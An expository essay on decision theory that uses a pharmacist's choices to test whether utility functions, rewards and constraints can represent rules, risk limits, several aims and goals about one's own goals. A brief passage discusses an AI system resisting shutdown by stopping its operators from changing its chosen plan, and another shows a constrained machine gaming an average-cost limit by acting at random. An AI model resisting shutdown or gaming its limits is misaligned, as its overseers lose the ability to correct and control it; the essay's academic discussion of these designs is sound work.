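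- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is not right in any other choice that includes x.

Mara's rule violates agent neutrality if it applies to every pharmacist. Mara should choose a world in which only her colleague breaks it over one in which only she does, and her colleague should make the opposite choice. If we instead rank worlds as seen from a particular person's position, many different rankings fit the theory, because it never requires us to compare a world from Mara's position with one from her colleague's. Brown takes consequentialism to claim that there is exactly one thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximise, and these rankings don't identify a single such thing.

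A theory with several absolute rules can violate the ban on dilemmas. Suppose Mara also has a rule never to leave a patient without essential medicine, and a diabetic arrives who needs insulin but has no prescription. Whatever she does is wrong, but a ranking of her options always has something at the top. The philosopher Martin Peterson has suggested a cyclic ranking, in which each option ranks below another, but Brown requires rankings to be transitive. Dreier answers that a theory with such dilemmas isn't plausible. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, and he welcomes the fact that consequentialism excludes them, because this shows that consequentialism isn't empty.

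To illustrate dominance, Brown imagines a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. If the available acts produce 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, the cut-off is 96, so the act that produces 100 is right and the act that produces 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, the cut-off falls to 80 and the act that produces 80 is right too. The act that produces 100 is available in both cases, so no fixed ranking of outcomes gives both verdicts.

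These results matter less if we only want to describe Mara. Her utility function doesn't have to suit her colleagues or be unique. We can't see a dilemma in her behaviour either, since she will do something about the diabetic. The ranking leaves out only her belief that either choice would have been wrong. Dominance is more of a problem, because one person can easily settle for whatever is good enough among her current options. To give her a utility function, we would have to describe each option partly by what else was available, as we did with Mara's tea.

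A ranking may give the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because breaking a promise is wrong. Christopher Howard considered someone who refuses to kill one person to stop the mafia from killing five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks consequentialisers must explain her refusal by a self-indulgent preference for keeping her own hands clean, when the real reason is the value of the person she would have to kill. Consequentialisers can reply that she has the preference because she respects that person. Similarly, Mara might say that she refuses the tablets because they could harm the woman. A preference for histories in which she breaks no rules would be at best one step in that explanation.

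*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that the method fails even for standard versions of Kantian and Aristotelian ethics. The method also isn't unique to consequentialism, since we could "Kantianise" utilitarianism by saying that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure. If we can translate this easily in both directions, finding a ranking that fits Mara's refusals is poor evidence that she uses one.

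Some philosophers translate a theory only for convenience. Seth Lazar consequentialises his own deontological theory so he can use decision theory to work out what it requires when people don't have all the facts. Mara needs similar help, because her rule as stated doesn't cover a prescription that might be forged.

### Two prescriptions at 4%

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for anyone who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. They imagine a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Killing him may be permissible if he is, but otherwise we would be killing an innocent person.

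If a rule forbids any risk of a breach, Mara can't fill any prescriptions, because any of them might be forged. A rule that forbids only what is certain to be a breach almost never applies, since even a customer with no prescription in his hand might have an electronic one that she has failed to find. A natural compromise is to limit the risk she may take. Suppose Mara may fill a prescription for a good enough reason if the chance of a forgery is below 5%, but must not fill it, whatever the reason, if the chance is higher.

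Now two customers come in with unrelated prescriptions, each with a 4% chance of being a forgery. She may fill either one. But the chance that at least one is a forgery is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so if we count filling both as a single act, she may not do it. After filling seventeen such prescriptions, she has more likely than not broken her rule, though she stayed within the limit each time. What she may do therefore depends on how we divide her evening into acts. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists partition sensitivity and threshold manipulation among the problems for views that ignore small probabilities.

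We might apply the limit to Mara's whole career instead. But if she fills 100,000 prescriptions and the total risk must stay below 5%, each can have only about a one-in-two-million chance of being a forgery. Or we might judge each prescription as it comes in, on the grounds that the risk from earlier ones is in the past. She could then fill the two prescriptions one after the other but couldn't decide in advance to fill both, even though the result would be the same.

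*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that absolutists can answer the objection by using orthodox expected utility theory. This could work, for example, if benefits had a ceiling. Suppose a breach counts as a loss of 1,000 for Mara, and all the benefits she could bring about are together worth less than 900. Then no benefit, including the mortgage, justifies a breach she is certain of, but serving one customer still justifies a risk below 0.1%. There is also no sudden limit at 5%. Each of the two doubtful prescriptions carries an expected loss of 40, so if each is worth 50 to her, she may fill one or both.

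This version of the finite penalty fits Mara better than the one we started with. Its drawback is that extra benefits must count for less and less as the total approaches 900. If she could already help a very large number of people, she would hardly care about helping another thousand.

Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests that the puzzles about risk come partly from measuring it only by probability. We could also ask how abnormal things would have to be for the harm to happen. If a regular customer's prescription, on the usual surgery's paper, turned out to be forged, that would call for some special explanation, but it would not if the dose had been visibly altered. On this measure, filling two unsuspicious prescriptions is no riskier than filling the more suspicious of them, because the harm would still require at least one of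 the same abnormal events. But the same is true of filling a thousand unsuspicious prescriptions, even if it is almost certain that at least one of them is forged.

### Answers that people refuse to sell

If we are mentalists about decision theory, we can also ask whether someone with a firm rule weighs a very large disutility from breaking it or just remembers the rule. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, tried to find out by offering people money to give up their values.

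Forty-three adults took part in the study, and 32 of them had their brains scanned. They first read 124 statements one at a time, from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". The statements formed 62 opposing pairs, and the participants then chose one statement from each pair. They also answered questions about hypothetical offers of money.

The researchers announced an auction only afterwards. For each answer, a participant could name a price from $1 to $100 for switching to the opposite answer, or refuse to sell. Two dice then produced a number up to 100. If the number was higher than her price, she sold the answer for that many dollars, so overstating her price could only lose her a sale she wanted. At the end she had to sign a list of her answers, including the ones she had sold. The researchers counted an answer as sacred if she refused to sell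 it.

On average, participants put 58.6% of their answers up for sale. Between 6 and 14 months later, 28 of the scanned participants opted to repeat their choices. Their sacred answers were 96.4% consistent with the earlier ones and more stable than the rest. They gave "right and wrong" as their reason for 73.2% of sacred answers and 27.8% of the answers they had been willing to sell.

The brain scans supported the same conclusion. When participants first read the statements, those they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which earlier studies had linked to moral judgement, and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which had been linked to remembering rules. Berns and colleagues expected that if a sacred value were just a very high utility, the strongest activity would be in areas that track utility, but they didn't find this. Some of those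 areas, in the parietal cortex, were more active for the answers that participants were willing to sell.

This is some evidence that people remember a rule, but the prefrontal area also plays a part in language. The researchers checked that the difference wasn't due to the length of the statements, how many associations their words had or whether the law covered them. A bigger weakness is that the payments were small. Participants received the average over all their items, so even a $100 sale added only about $1.60 to their pay, and someone with a modest finite penalty for breaking the rule would also have refused. The researchers reply that few people named prices near $100, which suggests that a higher limit would have made little difference. But the study didn't test much larger sums, such as enough to pay off a mortgage.

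A 2019 study, *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, asked supporters of an Al Qaeda associate how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Their average rating was 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for others. They answered faster for the sacred ones, in 4.72 seconds instead of 5.49, and showed less activity in brain areas associated with deliberation. This could mean they were recalling a rule, but people also answer quickly when one option is much better than the other, as when deciding whether to bet a prize on 2 + 2 = 4. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, adds that the researchers selected these participants for their extreme views, which limits what we can infer about other people.

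### Keeping the rule out of the score

Engineers often want a machine to do a task as well as it can without exceeding some limit. One way to state this is as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the situations a machine may be in, what it can do in each, how likely each act is to lead to each new situation, and a reward r for each step. The constrained version adds one or more separate costs c, each with its own limit d. The machine should choose a policy that solves this problem:

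maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d for every cost.

E[Σ r] is the expected total reward, and E[Σ c] is the expected total cost. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) gives a version for tasks with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less.

*Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation* (2020) compares setting limits on costs with combining everything into one score. In one scenario, a designer who wanted a single score would weight the task at 0.27 and three costs at 0.34, 0.17 and 0.22. With limits, she would instead cap the expected totals of the three costs at 1, 20 and 40. A limit may be easier to choose than a weight because she doesn't have to decide how much of the task a unit of each cost is worth.

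A penalty can imitate a limit, but its size has to change with the circumstances. Suppose a machine does Mara's job with a limit of 0.05 expected breaches an evening. One evening ten customers come in, each worth 1, and the chances that their prescriptions are forged are 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. The machine fills the two safest prescriptions and fills the third with a probability of two-thirds, which brings it exactly to the limit. A penalty of about 33 per breach would put the cut-off in the same place. The next evening the chances run from 0.1% to 1%. With a penalty of 33, the machine would fill all ten prescriptions and exceed the limit, so the penalty would have to rise to 100.

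Because the limit applies to an average, the machine can also exploit it by acting at random. Suppose the only customer one evening has a prescription with a 6% chance of being a forgery. Filling it would exceed the limit. But if the machine tosses a coin and fills it only on heads, the chance of a breach is 3%, and the machine does better on average than by refusing. It therefore ranks the coin toss above refusing, and refusing above filling. This breaks the independence axiom, much as Mara's preferences about the holiday draw did. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses constrained processes as a challenge to the idea that a single reward can express every goal. The paper's proof that a suitable reward exists assumes that the goals can be "rationally expressed", and preferences that break independence don't meet the usual standard for that.

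A limit on the average is weaker than Mara's rule, because it would allow a machine to hand over tablets without a prescription on one evening in twenty. To rule this out, engineers can require the constraint to hold at every step. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states this requirement as h(x) ≤ 0 for every state x that the machine will ever reach, where h measures how far a state is beyond what the designer permits. But this formulation assumes that each act has one predictable result. If Mara's machine can't reliably tell which prescriptions are genuine, its designer again has to choose between forbidding all risk and setting a limit on it.

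*Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) shows how to turn constraints at every step back into penalties. Each penalty can be as large as needed, so the score of a policy that breaks a constraint even once has no lower limit, which again amounts to an infinite penalty. The method assumes that at least one policy satisfies all the constraints. If the designer includes both of Mara's rules and the diabetic comes in without a prescription, no policy satisfies both, and someone has to decide which rule the machine may break.

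## Several goals of different kinds

Ngo also complained that utility theory assigns value to a single type of thing, while people have many kinds of goals. Mara wants to open a second shop by spring and to keep insulin in stock. She also wants to be patient when she explains a medicine, and to be as good a pharmacist as the woman who trained her. We call all of these goals, but they differ in what counts as success and in what Mara does next.

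Having a second shop is a state to reach, so once it opens Mara has succeeded and can stop working towards it. Keeping insulin in stock is never finished, and if she runs out, she orders more and carries on with the same goal. Patience is a way of doing something, so explaining more medicines or handing out leaflets instead wouldn't serve that goal any better. Her old teacher is an ideal, which she may get closer to every year without ever being able to say she has reached it.

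A decision theorist can represent all four goals by assigning numbers to histories, for example by adding 50 to any history in which the shop opens by spring and one point for each day with insulin on the shelf. This works for patience too, because a utility function can depend on what an agent does as well as on what it owns. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) stresses this point about AI systems.

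But Pettit's point about whole outcomes applies here too, since the total doesn't show which goals contributed to it. To predict what Mara will do if someone steals the insulin, we have to find the part of the function that rewards a stocked shelf, which amounts to the goal itself.

### Three plans for the evenings

Mara has to choose her opening hours for next year. She wants to serve people who can only come in after work, and she wants evenings at home. Her three plans score as follows out of 10:

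| Plan | Customers | Evenings at home | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open late every evening | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Open late on alternate evenings | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Close at six every evening | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Alternate evenings score 4 instead of 5 because customers forget which evening it is, and Mara can't join a choir that meets every Tuesday.

The simplest way to combine the aims is to weight them and add. If customers get a weight w between 0 and 1 and evenings get 1 − w, the plans are worth 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). For the middle plan to win, w would have to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6. A weighted sum therefore never ranks it first, yet many people in Mara's position would choose it because they would hate to lose either aim completely. Multiplying the scores instead does rank the middle plan first, so one utility function can represent wanting both.

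The middle plan also comes first if we add the square roots of the scores, which gives totals of about 3.2, 4 and 3.2. So perhaps Mara has two separate goals that we can add, and we only measured them badly. We can test this with two imaginary coin tosses. In the first, heads gives her 10 on both aims and tails gives 0 on both. In the second, heads gives her 10 for customers and 0 for evenings, and tails gives the reverse. Each toss offers an even chance of 10 or 0 on each aim, so anyone who values the aims separately and adds the results must be indifferent between the tosses, however she rescales the scores. The product of the scores has an expected value of 50 for the first toss and 0 for the second. If Mara prefers the first because she can't enjoy her evenings while her customers go without, no sum of separate goals can represent her preferences.

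Her friends know that she wants to serve people after work and also wants her evenings, so they would probably guess that she will choose the middle plan. They would find it harder to say what she would do if late opening scored 10 for customers and 1 for evenings. Alternate evenings would still have the higher product, 16 to 10, but late opening would now have the higher sum of square roots, about 4.2 to 4. As with the cream, the ordinary description fits both answers because it leaves out how much of one aim she would give up for the other. The product specifies this trade-off for every pair of scores. Starting from 4 and 4, for example, she would give up 0.8 points of customers for one more point of evenings, since 3.2 × 5 = 16.

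### The egg and the wedding album

Mara may not know her own rate of exchange, or she may not have one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither. A person who was exactly indifferent would choose the egg if a dollar were added to it, just as she would choose the larger pot if a dollar were added to one of two ten-dollar pots. But many people would find the choice between the egg and the album no easier with the dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It means their preferences are incomplete, which violates the completeness axiom.

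A sceptic might reply that the dollar does make people prefer one option, but too slightly for anyone to notice. We can then offer a hundred dollars. That ought to settle the choice if the egg and the album were nearly equal, yet some people would still hesitate. The sceptic might also say that these people have a ranking but don't know what it is. They could then average over the rankings they think they might have, and a dollar would still change the average. If people still hesitate after considering both replies, the case for gaps is strong, though it rests on what they report about themselves.

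In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) say that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life. They see a good reason to revise orthodox decision theory in the fact that it treats people with such preferences as irrational and gives them no advice. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau shows that without completeness, but with the other usual axioms, a set of expected utilities represents the agent instead of just one.

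Suppose Mara, choosing her opening hours, thinks customers deserve between 30% and 70% of the weight and can't be more precise. She would prefer a plan that scored 5 on both aims to alternate evenings, because it does better at every weight in that range. Late opening beats alternate evenings only if customers get more than 40%, and early closing beats them only if customers get less than 60%, so neither is better across the whole range. If she may choose any plan that no other available plan beats at every weight in the range, she may choose alternate evenings, even though they don't come first at any single weight.

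### Paying for nothing

Many writers on AI risk have claimed that theorems show an agent like this is liable to choose dominated options, as is any other agent that we can't represent as maximising expected utility. An option is dominated if another available option is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Thornley reviewed the theorems that people cite and found none that proves this claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's are not about dominated options. The "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining arguments, money pumps, are not theorems because they rest on assumptions that someone can reject.

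The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money-pump argument for completeness. To use Thornley's example, suppose a woman owns the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers her the album for both, and since she doesn't prefer what she has, she may accept. He then offers her only the egg for the album. She doesn't prefer the album either, so she may accept again. She can lose a dollar this way and gain nothing, even if she knows about both offers in advance.

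Her preferences allowed her to make these trades but didn't require them. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. He shows that she can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can reason backwards from the last one. The result matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's pumps for them assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

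Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea into a general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans still open to it that are acceptable by its preferences, and picks any that no other such plan strictly dominated at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent who follows the rule and has no circular strict preferences never settles on a plan that is strictly worse than another it could have carried out. The proof covers choices whose results depend on chance, but not every kind of surprise. An agent that discovers a new option too late may regret its choice, whether or not its preferences are complete.

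### A committee that needs everyone's consent

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth compared such an agent to a committee whose members each have an ordinary utility function and can each veto any change. Mara's committee might have one member who counts customers and one who counts free evenings. If she now stays open late every evening, the first member vetoes a switch to staying open late on alternate evenings. If she now closes at six, the second member vetoes that switch, so her hours stay the same in both cases.

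Each change this committee accepts makes at least one member better off and none worse off, so a series of changes can't bring it back to where it started. But no single utility function describes its preferences. The committee prefers a plan that scores 5 on both aims to alternate evenings, and it ranks neither against late opening. If unranked options had equal utility, both plans would have the same utility as late opening and therefore as each other, but the committee prefers one of them.

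Wentworth argued that any preferences over finitely many options can be represented by some committee of this kind, as long as the preferences contain no cycle. He gave the example of financial markets, which are hard to exploit but in general have no utility function, because a market's response to an offer depends on which traders have become rich. He also suggested that a person might behave roughly like such a committee, with their competing wants as its members.

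Four years later he changed his mind, after his fellow researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that the vetoes waste opportunities. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine that the two of them must share a pizza and value the toppings differently:

| Topping | David | John |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With their vetoes, they always keep what they have. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises David's average from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

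The terms of the agreement must depend on how often each topping is offered. If pepperoni were offered three times as often as anchovy, David would lose from the agreement, so he would give up his veto with a probability of only one in three, and both would gain again. Whenever both have given up their vetoes, the pair rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so their preferences are complete. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences generally have an incentive to complete them.

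They list several weak points in their own argument. The pair ignore the future when they trade but think about it when they make the agreement. They also have to expect the same offers, or they might not find terms that suit both. Thornley objected that the argument covers only one way to decide, rejecting anything that any member ranks below the current option. An agent that plans ahead could accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni without changing its preferences. This answer works better for one person than for two, because once the pair have the anchovy pizza, David has the topping he likes best and John has only David's promise that they will move on.

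### The mule between hay and water

An agent that never agrees to complete its preferences may still come to act as if it had. The woman who gave up the egg and the dollar for the album will now refuse the egg every time, just as she would if she preferred the album. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves that it has limits. If no new options turn up, the agent's choice remains arbitrary among all the options acceptable at the outset. If new ones do turn up, the limit depends on how the options group together. For example, the woman can rank eggs with different amounts of cash, and she can rank albums the same way, but she can't rank any egg against any album. With two such groups, her choice stays open between at least two options, however many offers she has faced.

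Wentworth thought this missed the point. As he understood Petersen's rule, the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start, and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Thornley hoped to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, and so don't resist being switched off. Wentworth feared that under this rule, such a system would choose either a plan in which someone presses the off button or a plan in which nobody does, and would then stop its operators from changing the outcome.

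Petersen replies that what an agent ends up doing doesn't tell us what else it would have accepted. He imagines a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it might just as well have gone to the water. He is right that the walk doesn't reveal a preference for hay. But for someone who may need to shut an agent down, it matters more whether the agent will resist attempts to change its course, and the bounds on trammelling don't settle that by themselves. Petersen grants that the relevant question is whether gaps in the agent's preferences disappear in a way that matters, which depends on the particular preferences and choices involved.

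### Raising one aim at a time

Mara could also choose her hours without comparing her aims at all. In aspiration adaptation theory, which the economist Reinhard Selten first worked out with Heinz Sauermann in 1962, a person has several goals and a target for each. For any set of targets, she knows which goal is most urgent to improve and which she would let slip first. If she can meet all her targets, she raises the most urgent one that can go up by a step. If she can't, she lowers the target for the goal she would let slip first. She stops when she can meet every target and can't raise any of them.

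Suppose Mara can serve 60 customers a week after six o'clock and have two evenings at home, or 50 customers and three evenings, or 40 customers and four evenings. She begins by aiming for 40 customers and two evenings. Evenings seem more urgent, so she raises that target to three. Now customers seem more urgent, so she raises that target to 50. She can't raise either target further without lowering the other, so she stops. If her assistant leaves and she can no longer meet both targets, she lowers her customer target back to 40.

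She never decides how many customers an evening is worth. She only has to say which aim matters more at the moment, which most people can do. Selten intended the theory for people who have neither the time nor the ability to compare everything with everything else. The drawback is that the result depends on where she begins. If her first targets had been 60 customers and one evening, she would have raised the evenings to two and stopped there. A utility function over customers and evenings can explain both results only if it ranks them equally.

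### Rewards for single steps

In his exchange with Demski, Ngo suggested talking about reward functions instead of utility functions, since rewards already apply to a series of decisions. The standard kind is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. The reward hypothesis is the idea that we can express any goal as maximizing the total of such rewards.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that no Markov reward can express. For example, if the reward depends only on a machine's position on a grid and its move, it can't express the task of always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

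In a simplified version of another of their examples, a machine in Mara's shop fills each of two display shelves with either vitamins or bandages, and she wants the shelves to differ. Let v₁ and b₁ be the rewards for putting vitamins or bandages on the first shelf, and v₂ and b₂ the rewards for the second. The totals for differing shelves, v₁ + b₂ and b₁ + v₂, must each be higher than both totals for matching shelves, v₁ + v₂ and b₁ + b₂. But each pair of totals adds up to v₁ + b₁ + v₂ + b₂, so no choice of rewards can meet this requirement.

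Anyone would understand "make the shelves different". We could express this task with a reward by letting the second shelf's reward depend on what is on the first, but we would then be describing the situation in more detail to suit the goal, as we did with Mara's tea. Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small simulated environments, typically with four situations and three possible acts. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became more varied. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward, or showing that none exists, when the designer knows the environment.

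One of their counterexamples, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also discusses, involves two policies that differ only in a situation the machine never reaches. Both policies earn the same total under any reward, so no reward can rank one above the other. Mara might still care what her machine would do in a fire, even if the shop never has one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all the policies in the right order. Making the right policy come out best is easier, and a designer can always do it if that policy involves no memory or chance. The full ranking matters because engineers can rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment and have to choose among imperfect ones.

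By this test, a single reward can combine several goals only as a weighted sum. If a machine has two aims, each with its own reward, then except in special cases no single reward ranks its policies by the product of the two totals. The lexical ranking we tried for Mara's rule also fails, as does ranking policies by the lower of the two totals. Under that last ranking, what the machine should do next may depend on how much it has already achieved on each aim, but a Markov reward doesn't depend on the past. A utility function over whole histories can, so this limit applies to rewards and not to utility functions in general.

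Skalse and Abate's most unusual example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". A delivery machine that follows it mustn't roll down a kerb it can't climb back up, though it never actually has to go back. With a map of the town, we can penalise every place that has no way back. Skalse and Abate prove that some ordinary reward will work for each environment, but that no single reward will work for all of them. We would have to mark the penalties again for the next town, though a human courier could follow the same instruction in both.

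Machines can still learn many such tasks with specialised methods, including some that keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of policies that involve no chance, there is a collection of rewards that characterises it. In the shelves example, we could count the shelves with vitamins and the shelves with bandages separately, and require each count to be at least one.

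## Goals about one's own goals

Mara wishes she cared less about her shop's star ratings. That wish is a meta-goal, a kind of goal that Richard Ngo thought folk psychology handles better than utility theory.

### Wanting to want

Philosophers began to study desires about one's own desires closely after Harry Frankfurt published *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* in 1971. In Frankfurt's terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a particular desire. He thought that many animals have first-order desires, but that only humans appear able to evaluate their own.

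*Frankfurt's Theory* describes Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and thinks it might help her to know what craving the drug is like. She wants to want the drug, but she doesn't want to take it. An addict who hates his addiction wants both to take the drug and to stay off it, and he wants the desire to stay off it to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls this last want a second-order volition, and calls someone who has none a "wanton". A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

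When someone likely to leave a review comes in at ten to six, Mara, a pharmacist, wants both to stay and to go home, and she wants to act on the desire to go home. She usually stays. A pharmacist who didn't care which desire she acted on (a "wanton") could make exactly the same choices, so a utility function that only summarises choices would be the same for both.

The philosopher and decision theorist Richard Jeffrey took up Frankfurt's idea in *Preference among Preferences* (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). "Mara prefers staying to going home" can be true or false, so Mara can also have a preference about whether it is true. A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to be someone who prefers abstaining. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the first is about smoking and the second is about which preference he has.

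In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen made a different complaint, that economists give a person one ranking and expect it to describe his choices, his interests, his welfare and his view of what he ought to do. Someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", Sen says in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). He was especially concerned with what he called commitment, which he distinguished from sympathy. Suppose Mara stays late to help a sick customer. She acts from sympathy if she stays because his suffering upsets her and helping him makes her feel better, but from commitment if she stays because she thinks she should, even though she would be happier at home.

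John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one ethical and one personal. But *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that this gives no basis for choosing between the rankings when they conflict. Sen proposed ranking the rankings. We could write three tables for Mara, with a star worth half a point in the first, a tenth of a point in the second and nothing in the third. The first table fits what she does, but she would most like to be someone the third one fits. Her wish to care less is then a ranking of the three tables. If she also wished she fretted less about caring, we would need another ranking above that one.

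### Propositions instead of worlds

Abram Demski agreed with Ngo that utility functions are too narrow, because they assign value to only one type of thing, such as whole worlds. But he thought utility theory could work without utility functions, and had explained how in his 2020 essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*.

The essay argues against what Demski calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, down to its particles or whatever else it is made of, and a utility function computes a number from that description. If Mara values patience, her function has to compute from the particles whether anyone is being patient. To include her wish about ratings, it would first have to identify her desires from the particles.

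Demski prefers a theory that Jeffrey devised and the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized. It assigns both probabilities and values to propositions, which say that something is the case. "Mara cares less about ratings" is a proposition, just like "the man gets his cream", so it can have its own value. Wishes about wishes need no extra ranking, because they are also about propositions.

The values have to fit together. If X and Y can't both be true, and at least one has some chance of being true, then

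V(X or Y) = [P(X)·V(X) + P(Y)·V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)],

where P is probability and V is value, which Jeffrey calls desirability. The value of "X or Y" is the average of the two values, weighted by how likely each is. It can't be higher than the better of the two or lower than the worse, a principle that Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, takes as basic to this whole family of theories.

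Mara might think about next year like this:

| Proposition | Probability | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She cares less about ratings and has a calm day | 0.15 | 10 |
| She cares less about ratings and has a bad day | 0.05 | 2 |
| She doesn't care less and has a calm day | 0.30 | 9 |
| She doesn't care less and has a bad day | 0.50 | 3 |

The value of caring less is (0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.20 = 8. The value of not caring less is (0.30 × 9 + 0.50 × 3) / 0.80 = 5.25, so she would rather care less.

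These values measure how welcome a piece of news would be. Bradley assigns zero to anything the agent is already certain of, so the zero point here is 5.8, her average over all four rows. Measured from there, caring less has a value of 2.2 and not caring less has a value of −0.55. The second value is small because she already thinks there is an 80% chance that she won't change, so the news would hardly disappoint her.

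We could value a calm day at 10 without knowing the value of a whole world. That 10 may be an average over days with choir practice and days without. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on whether the swimmer gets cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on whether he drowns. Bolker's axioms assume that we can divide every proposition further in this way, so there are no final outcomes whose value is independent of what the agent believes.

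Jeffrey's theory has another advantage for meta-goals. To find Mara's utilities by the standard method, we asked her to compare lotteries with stated probabilities. To apply that method to her meta-goals, we would have to offer her a coin toss that makes her care less about ratings if it lands heads, and no coin can do that. Broome gives the similar example of a coin that determines tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey's theory, Mara only compares propositions that already have some probability for her, so she can keep her actual beliefs about what causes what.

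But we can then learn less about Mara from her preferences. As Broome notes, the theory allows a wider range of utility scales than the standard one does, and the probabilities can shift along with them. For example, we can measure each proposition's value v from 5.8, multiply its probability by 1 + 0.1v, and divide v by the same factor. This keeps the propositions in the same order and still satisfies the averaging formula. But Mara's chance of coming to care less rises from 20% to 24.4%, and we can't tell from her preferences which figure is right.

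After Demski described this approach, Ngo said he hadn't thought about it enough to engage with it, and tentatively withdrew his objection as far as utility theory was concerned. He kept his wider doubt about whether utility theory is a good guide to what agents want.

### Welcoming a change and endorsing it

Mara would welcome the change, since 8 is higher than 5.25, but this doesn't show that she disapproves of caring about ratings. Her chance of a calm day is 75% if she cares less and 37.5% if she doesn't. If the chance were 37.5% either way, caring less would be worth only 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 2 = 5, which is lower than 5.25. So with these numbers, Mara wants to care less only because she expects more calm days.

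She might instead think that a pharmacist shouldn't judge herself by stars, and want to stop even if her days were no calmer. We could represent this by raising the values in the first two rows, but those values would also be higher if her brother had promised her £10,000 for caring less. We could separate the money from the change by asking how she would value each without the other. If she still wants to care less without the money, we know that something else about the change matters to her, but the number doesn't show whether she thinks the concern is beneath her or finds it tiring. Pettit found the same limitation in the value of any whole outcome.

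The formula can at least represent Frankfurt's psychologist, who gives a high value to craving the drug without taking it and a low value to craving it and taking it. The addict who hates his addiction may give high values both to resisting the craving and to not having it. For Frankfurt, a person differs from a wanton in taking sides between her own desires. Jeffrey's theory can represent which desire she would like to win, but it doesn't treat taking sides as a separate attitude.

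Even if Mara strongly prefers to care less about ratings, she may have no reason to try. Perhaps she worries about ratings only in years when business is poor, and poor business also causes the bad days. Caring less would then be a sign that business is good, but training herself to ignore ratings wouldn't bring in more customers. This is a standard objection to Jeffrey's theory from people who think we should choose acts by what they cause. Broome thinks the objection may succeed against the theory as an account of how to decide, but not as an account of what is valuable. An account of what is valuable is enough to answer Ngo, who claimed only that utility theory couldn't assign value to goals, but it doesn't settle whether caring less would do Mara any good.

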